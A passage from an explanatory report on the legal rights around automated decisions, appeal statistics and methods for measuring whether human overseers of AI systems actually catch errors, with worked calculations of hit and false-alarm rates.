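| Correction | Of inaccurate data | No separate right | Of the decision and, if necessary, the system |
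| Remedy | Court action and compensation | A complaint to the market surveillance authority | Compensation and impartial dispute resolution |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR provides the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a solely automated decision on a contract or on explicit consent. If a law authorises the decision instead, as it might at a public agency, that law must contain its own safeguards. None of these protections covers the man if the caseworker was meaningfully involved, because the decision was then not solely automated.

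Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of that gap. It lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation from a deployer that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not cover critical infrastructure, allows for exceptions in other laws, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. People can hardly use it before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed high-risk rules. Even then, it does not entitle the man to a new decision.

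The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes furthest. It protects people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Most of its rights apply even if an automated system only supported the decision, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The platform must also employ enough competent overseers, give them authority to override the system, and protect them from dismissal for doing their job. Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information.

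The directive does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. The deadline for correcting an unlawful decision can also pass before the platform has to answer a request for review, because the platform must correct the decision within two weeks of making it but has two weeks from the worker's request to reply. If it suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it may reply as late as 24 March, nine days after the deadline for correcting the suspension. The rights to an explanation and review also do not cover workers who count as business users under an older EU regulation, which could affect some self-employed people.

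Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports this count from the news site EUobserver and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. In late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). On the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). The Commission can take governments to court, which can fine them, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with a whistleblower directive.

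Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who does not find the delay in implementing the directive especially dramatic but warns that some national laws could reduce existing protection. The delay already affects a courier in Berlin, who has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law until Germany acts, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

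### How many people appeal and how many win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health programme for older and disabled people. These plans often require approval before treatment, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by an American health policy research organisation, contains these figures:

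| Medicare Advantage in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Decisions on requests for approval | 52.8 million |
| Full or partial denials | 4.1 million (7.7% of decisions) |
| Denials that patients or their doctors appealed | About 470,000 (11.5% of denials) |
| Denials that insurers fully or partly overturned | About 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) |

The data do not identify which denials involved AI, so they are evidence about appeals in general. They may overstate how often people contest automated decisions elsewhere, because a patient often has a doctor who can file the appeal, whereas a benefit claimant usually has nobody to do this.

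The success rate of appeals covers only the denials that people contested, so it can't establish how many of all denials were wrong. In the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's rehabilitation algorithm, patients' families alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90% because patients won about 90% of their appeals. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the 90% figure is based on about two patients in every thousand.

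People who appeal are not a random sample. If patients appeal mainly when they have a strong case, the other denials contain fewer errors, but if the sickest patients are too exhausted to appeal, the other denials may contain just as many errors, or more. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the Medicare Advantage figures fit an error rate anywhere from 9% of denials, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong. The 9% may itself be too high. KFF notes that some patients may have won because they supplied a document missing from the first request, in which case the insurer may have decided correctly on what it had. Appeals also don't reveal wrongful approvals, because the people who receive them have no reason to complain.

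Success rates also depend on how the appeal works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in plans under Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically examines any denial that the insurer upholds. US government inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, a high success rate can reflect good reviews as well as bad first decisions. The 67% is not comparable with the previous year's 80.7%, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

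A deployer can learn more from the reasons for successful appeals than from their number. If 40 of 50 successful claimants sent a tenancy agreement, the agency should start asking for one on the application form. To estimate its error rate, it would have to check refusals that nobody appealed.

### Whether people have a right to a human decision

All these procedures still allow a machine to make the first decision. Some people think that is wrong for important decisions, even if the machine is accurate. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view that deserves attention. He was writing about legal procedure in general, but defenders of human decisions can use the same argument. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add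 that those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. Unlike a machine, a caseworker may one day need help with her own rent and have her own case judged.

However, human decision-makers often ignore the point of view of the people affected. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which seems unlikely to have served patients' dignity. Requiring human decisions can also harm other people. If a machine would wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 tenants and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 60, requiring caseworkers means that 40 more people lose help with their rent. The argument that only a person can listen is also weaker now that AI systems can read a tenancy agreement and respond to the evidence in it.

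In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, and found that none justifies it in general. Human judgement is also biased and hard to inspect. Huq instead proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. He thought this would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better. It would give the government a reason to improve the system for everybody, whereas a successful appeal may help only one person.

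Calibration describes a group of cases. Suppose the rent system gives 100 applicants an 82% chance of living with a partner, and 82 of them do. The system is perfectly calibrated, but if the agency refuses everyone in the group, it wrongly refuses the other 18. Telling one of the 18 that the system is well calibrated does not answer his complaint. He needs someone to look at his tenancy agreement. Other disputes are about what the law means rather than what the system predicts. If two flatmates buy food together and one sometimes lends the other money, an official has to decide what the law means by a couple, and someone should be answerable for that decision.

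Huq's position could allow a better machine to decide the case again with the tenancy agreement as new evidence. A second system with different data might well catch the error, so this is logically possible, although Levitina holds that the final judge of an automated decision "could not logically" be more automation. The better reason for a human reviewer is that the man can ask that person to justify the decision, and the reviewer can make an exception or tell the legislator that the rule works badly.

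This supports a right to a human decision on appeal more strongly than a right to one from the start. For some decisions, there is a case for both. The Platform Work Directive requires a human decision before a worker loses an account, because even a few days without income can do serious harm. For ordinary grants and refusals, a well-tested machine could decide first, as long as people can easily reach someone who can change the result.

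Reviewing only the refusals that people appeal is also cheaper. The benefits agency would need 25 reviewers to check all 1,500 refusals its system proposes each day. If people appealed only 11.5% of them, as in Medicare Advantage, ten reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each appeal. But if clearer letters tripled the number of appeals, the agency would need 29 reviewers, nine more than it has, so it can save money by keeping its letters vague.

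## Testing whether oversight works and deciding what to do if it does not

The agency cannot learn from appeals whether its caseworkers catch the system's mistakes, because most people never contest a refusal. It has to test the oversight directly, which requires a definition of success. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, call oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. Gaube and colleagues judge it by how much less likely and less severe the harm becomes. Both definitions imply that oversight works if the system does less harm with an overseer than without one.

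The comparison has to include the harm that overseers cause. An agency that counts only the errors its caseworkers catch, and not the ones they introduce, could never find that they make decisions worse.

### Calculating whether an overseer helps

Suppose a share p of the system's outputs is wrong. The overseer corrects a share h of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct ones. For each decision, oversight removes p × h errors on average and adds (1 − p) × f. The number of errors therefore falls only if

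p × h > (1 − p) × f

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. An overseer who corrects 40% of the errors leaves 300. If the same overseer wrongly overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 285 new errors, for a total of 585, which is more than there were without oversight. The total rises even though 3% is much lower than 40%, because there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

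Some errors do more harm than others. The system's errors might leave tenants without help, while most wrong overrides give a payment to someone who narrowly fails to qualify. If a wrong override does one unit of harm and an uncorrected error does three, the system alone does 1,500 units. With the overseer, the 300 remaining errors do 900 units and the wrong overrides do 285, for a total of 1,185. Harm falls by about a fifth even though the number of errors rises. At these rates, oversight reduces harm whenever an uncorrected error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrong override.

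The agency should set both this ratio and the threshold for stopping the system before it sees any results. It should also do the calculation separately for proposed refusals and proposed awards, because overriding a correct refusal costs public money, while overriding a correct award can lead to a tenant losing their home.

The answer also depends on how good the system is. This is what happens if the overseer's two rates stay at 40% and 3%:

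| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions without the overseer | Errors with the overseer | Oversight reduces harm if an uncorrected error is worse than a wrong override by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 500 | 585 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 357 | 7.4 |

An overseer who improves the results of a poor system can therefore worsen those of a good one. In practice, h would probably fall too, because people check a reliable system less carefully. So the agency has to repeat its test after updates that improve the system, as well as those that might have made it worse.

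### Why the override rate is a poor measure

The overseer in the example overrides 200 wrong outputs and 285 correct ones, so 59% of the overrides are mistakes, and 300 errors get through. Because the overrides make up 4.85% of all decisions, a manager who knows that the system is wrong 5% of the time might wrongly conclude that the overseer finds nearly every error.

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers corrected the system's worst mistakes in the other 5% or introduced new ones.

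British and European data protection guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often, while the EDPS checklist advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. Both warnings are sensible, but neither justifies a target override rate. Caseworkers required to override 5% of outputs could comply by overriding one file in twenty at random. They would then correct 25 of the 500 errors but introduce 475 new ones, leaving 950.

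### Skill and suspicion

Managers who learn that their overseers miss 60% of errors may tell them to be more suspicious. Signal detection theory helps predict the result. It separates how well people can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before they act (their criterion). Sensitivity, written d′, equals z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of wrong outputs the overseer flags, f is the share of correct outputs the overseer flags, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A value of zero means the overseer is guessing. The overseer in the example scores about 1.6.

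A warning to be suspicious changes the criterion but does nothing for sensitivity. If sensitivity stays the same, the standard model gives roughly these results for a system that is wrong 5% of the time:

| How readily the overseer intervenes | Errors caught (h) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Errors left in 10,000 decisions | Units of harm, at three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 500 | 1,500 |
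| Reluctantly | 20% | 0.7% | 460 | 1,260 |
| As measured | 40% | 3% | 585 | 1,185 |
| Readily | 60% | 8.5% | 1,000 | 1,400 |

If all errors mattered equally, the reluctant overseer would be the best of the four. If one kind of error matters three times as much as the other, it is better to intervene more often, but the most suspicious overseer does more harm than the agency's current one. To improve sensitivity, the agency has to give its overseers better evidence, more time or more expertise.

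An overseer can catch almost every error and still be very bad at its job. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee recommendations, explains its measures with an example overseer that catches 99% of errors (the hit rate) but also overrides 58% of correct outputs (the false-alarm rate). In the example, the overseer would miss only five errors but would wrongly override 5,510 correct outputs. A vendor who advertises that a reviewer catches 99% of errors should therefore have to state the reviewer's false-alarm rate too.

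### Measuring the two rates

**Planted errors** are the most direct way to measure h. The tester puts wrong recommendations among the real ones and counts how many the overseers correct. The EDPS points to Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately gives the screener feedback. A benefits agency could take old files for which it knows the right answer and replace the recommendation with a wrong one.

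If overseers catch about 40% of errors, the tester needs to plant about 92 errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. A margin of five points requires four times as many. Suppose six caseworkers in an office each review 18 files a day and 2% of the recommendations are wrong, which gives about two real errors a day. If the tester planted two errors a day, the test would take 46 working days. Planting twenty a day would shorten it to about a week, but caseworkers would soon expect an error in every fifth or sixth file and look harder than usual.

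The planted errors should resemble mistakes the system really makes, such as treating flatmates as a couple, because anyone can spot an absurd one. The agency also has to make sure that a planted refusal is never sent out. Each caseworker would see only about 15 of the 92, so the margin of error for any one person would be roughly 25 percentage points, which is far too wide for ranking staff. Caseworkers who fear for their appraisals may also start overriding anything doubtful.

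The agency needs **blind second review** to measure f, because planted errors do not measure it. In blind second review, an experienced person decides a case again without seeing the system's output or the overseer's decision. If the logs keep both the original output and the final decision, the agency can estimate h and f from two samples. Suppose reviewers decide 200 of the 485 overridden cases again and find that the system was right in 118. They also examine 1,000 of the 9,515 accepted cases and find 32 errors. Scaled up to all the cases, these results give about 286 wrong overrides and 304 missed errors, so h is about 40% and f about 3%. The estimate of h is rough, since chance variation in the 32 errors alone means it could be anywhere from 33% to 50%.

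Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they get 5% of cases wrong, they will disagree with about 48 of the 968 correct decisions in the sample of accepted cases and find only about 30 of the 32 errors. Most of the disagreements would then be the reviewers' mistakes, so someone else has to settle each one, again without knowing who made which decision.

The EDPS checklist includes several controls that supply these data:

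| Control | What the agency can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Performance indicators such as the error detection rate and override frequency, which managers review regularly | Whether the catch rate is falling, and how many overrides reviewers need to check |
| A record and analysis of every override | How many overrides were wrong, once reviewers have judged them |
| Planted anomalies, with a record of accuracy and speed | The catch rate for known kinds of error |
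| An audit of a set share of logs, such as 10%, with positive and negative outcomes | Errors that overseers accepted, in awards as well as refusals |
| Rates of agreement between overseers | Whether competent people agree on what the right decision is |
| Regular tests of overseers without the system | Whether they have kept their skills, and how well people would do alone |
| An independent audit that includes the overseers | Whether the agency's own figures are reliable |

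A 10% sample of all decisions would contain 1,000 decisions but only about 49 overrides, too few to estimate the share of wrong overrides more precisely than plus or minus 14 percentage points. It is better to examine a larger share of the overrides. The agency should also compare results between groups of applicants, because an overseer who is accurate on average can still make wrong overrides that mostly disadvantage one group.

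Testing of this kind costs money and takes expertise. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast it with a checklist on which an auditor confirms that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists. The checklist is cheap, but an office can satisfy every item and still catch nothing. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that nobody can tell from an output whether a person was able to override it, and that evidence of procedure is a poor substitute. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, such as by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They leave open how often to repeat the test.

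They also note that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Two competent recruiters may disagree about which applicant is fairer to invite, so a tester cannot mark one decision as an error. The logistics company could still submit the same CV twice, changing only the name or sex, and see whether the recruiter's decision changes. This would test for one kind of unfairness, but not whether the ranking is fair overall.

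### Whether oversight should make a system acceptable

The calculation matters because governments often treat the presence of an overseer as a reason to permit a system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, more than half of them proposed or enacted laws, and concluded that they rely on oversight that most research suggests people cannot dependably provide. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use.

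One of Green's examples is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, it has to be good enough for that purpose, and the judges' discretion does not make it any better.

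Green proposes that before agencies adopt a system, they justify it in writing and give evidence that the planned oversight works. Developers would test people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring how they perform together in use. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

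Requiring evidence before adoption is reasonable, since the agency wants to rely on the overseer and can run the test. But caseworkers will probably catch more errors in a quiet laboratory than on a busy workday, so laboratory results are better used to decide whether to start a limited trial. Green also accepts that research may improve oversight, but leaves open how much.

Even excellent oversight would not settle whether the agency's rules are just or whether it should be collecting the data, because the two rates only measure whether decisions are correct under those rules. Green also argues that some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, violate rights however accurate they are, and that good oversight would only make them harder to oppose. People disagree about that example, but the agency has to decide such questions before it counts errors.

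Relying on overseers can also lead to them being blamed unfairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (M. C. Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash and protects the people inside. That person takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the organisation and the technology. The EDPS quotes Elish's remark, about an Air France crash, that people do badly when they have to jump into an emergency at the last minute.

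Green gives the example of Detroit police wrongly arresting a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who told a television programme that facial recognition had not failed. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but their superiors chose to give them a tool with that error rate.

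Measuring oversight in advance makes this kind of blame harder to sustain. An agency that knows its caseworkers catch 40% of errors has accepted that 60% will get through. When one of those errors causes an eviction, the agency cannot plausibly blame it on one caseworker's lapse.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, designs oversight on the assumption that overseers are fallible. Democracies hold elections and separate powers because those in office may be incompetent or self-interested, and these safeguards give citizens better grounds for trust. Laux derives six principles for oversight: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability in court, and transparency. All six apply to those who check decisions afterwards, such as auditors, and all except periodic mandates and limited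 powers also apply to caseworkers.

The agency should therefore not let the department under test assess its own performance. Rotating the auditors would help, since an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, though Laux concedes that each new auditor has to learn the system. The agency should also publish the results, and Laux wants technical standards to make disclosure compulsory. In 2023 Laux thought that reading a duty to test overseers' performance into the proposed AI Act would go too far, and Article 14 as adopted does not mention such tests. None of this is meant as an argument for removing human control.

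In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize marketing language that presents a system in the best light by mentioning a human without explaining what that person achieves. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They trace part of the confusion to the word "loop". A robot's controller sends instructions and receives signals back, so an engineer can place a person in an actual loop, but a system that scores loan applications usually has no such loop.

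Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human takes part in training or in decisions, what effect that person has, and whether anyone has evidence of it. They call the oversight likely humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on decisions. That label may be too harsh for a small company that sincerely believes in its oversight but has never measured it. A buyer can treat the company's claim of oversight as unproven and ask for h and f.

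### When imperfect oversight is better than none

Defenders of oversight can reply that it is useful even if it misses some errors, just as seat belts are useful even though they do not prevent every death. An overseer who catches four errors in ten spares some people serious harm. The evidence is also less bleak than the critics suggest. Sterz and colleagues describe it as mixed. In some tasks, for example, people and systems together were more accurate when the system narrowed the options and the person chose among them.

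The calculation supports this reply if the system makes a fair number of errors, those errors are much worse than wrong overrides, and overseers don't override too many correct outputs. Holding back a doubtful eviction notice for a day is a good example, because a needless delay does little harm and a wrongful eviction is a disaster. If 1% of notices are wrong, and an overseer catches 40% of the errors but needlessly delays 3% of the correct notices, the check is worthwhile as long as a wrongful eviction is more than 7.4 times as bad as a day's delay, which hardly anyone would dispute.

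The reply fails where a wrong override does as much harm as the error it was meant to prevent. If a system allocates a fixed number of hospital beds, moving one patient up means moving another down, and an overseer with the rates in the example would do more harm than good. The reply also fails if the overseer's presence leads the provider to test less or the legislator to permit a system that would otherwise be banned. Neither h nor f measures these effects.

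Being better than no oversight is also a low standard, because the agency could spend the money on something else. In the example, the overseer reduces harm from 1,500 units to 1,185. If the provider could lower the system's error rate from 5% to 4%, harm would fall to 1,200 without an overseer. The agency should ask whether the money spent on the 1,000 hours it takes to review 10,000 decisions would pay for that improvement.

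### What to do when oversight fails the test

**Repairing the role** makes sense when the agency can find out why overseers miss errors. It could give caseworkers the same planted files in a quiet room without a time limit. If they catch far more errors there than at their desks, the workload is probably the cause. If they do equally badly, they lack information or expertise. If they notice the errors but leave the recommendation in place, the problem is their authority or incentives. If the repair raised h to 60% and lowered f to 1%, the 10,000 decisions would contain 295 errors and harm would fall to 695 units. The agency should set a date for the new test and decide beforehand what result would be good enough, or the repair may go on for years while the system keeps running.

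**Narrowing the use** is better when oversight works for only some cases. Caseworkers might catch 70% of errors about who lives at an address, because they can ask for a tenancy agreement, but only 10% of errors in a forecast of next year's income, because they have nothing to check it against. The agency could keep using the system to determine who lives at an address and have caseworkers forecast income themselves. If the agency cannot separate the two in the software, it has to treat the whole recommendation as unchecked.

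**Automating openly** can be the more honest choice when the system is very accurate and overseers mostly add mistakes. At an error rate of 1% and a harm ratio of three to one, the overseer in the example raises harm from 300 units to 477. The agency could stop reviewing each decision, tell people that a machine decides, test the system more strictly, and spend the 1,000 hours on appeals, which is enough for 3,000 appeals at 20 minutes each. This option is lawful for significant decisions only if an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The AI Act still requires overseers for a high-risk system, so people would have to monitor it as a whole and be able to stop it. Green reaches a similar conclusion for trustworthy algorithms in decisions that need little discretion, where too much human involvement can make decisions worse.

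**Not deploying the system** is the right decision if none of these options is available. This happens when errors are grave and irreversible and overseers cannot catch enough of them, when the law requires meaningful human involvement that the agency cannot provide, or when nobody can find out whether decisions were right. Gaube and colleagues consider it an open question in their field what to do where meaningful oversight is not achievable. Under the 2019 guidelines, someone in command must at least be able to decide against using the system.

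Refusing to use the system can also lead to more errors. If caseworkers working alone would get 800 of 10,000 cases wrong, the system would produce fewer errors even with poor oversight, at 585. The agency should therefore measure caseworkers' error rate without the system before it decides, and look for other improvements, such as a clearer application form. Fewer errors still do not make up for a missing legal basis or for decisions that people cannot contest.

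If the system is already in use, switching it off does not correct the decisions it has made. At the rates in the example, every 10,000 past decisions include 300 errors that overseers did not correct and 285 that they introduced. The audit shows which types of case contain most of these errors. The agency should reopen those cases without waiting for people to appeal, starting with refusals that may have caused someone to lose their home.
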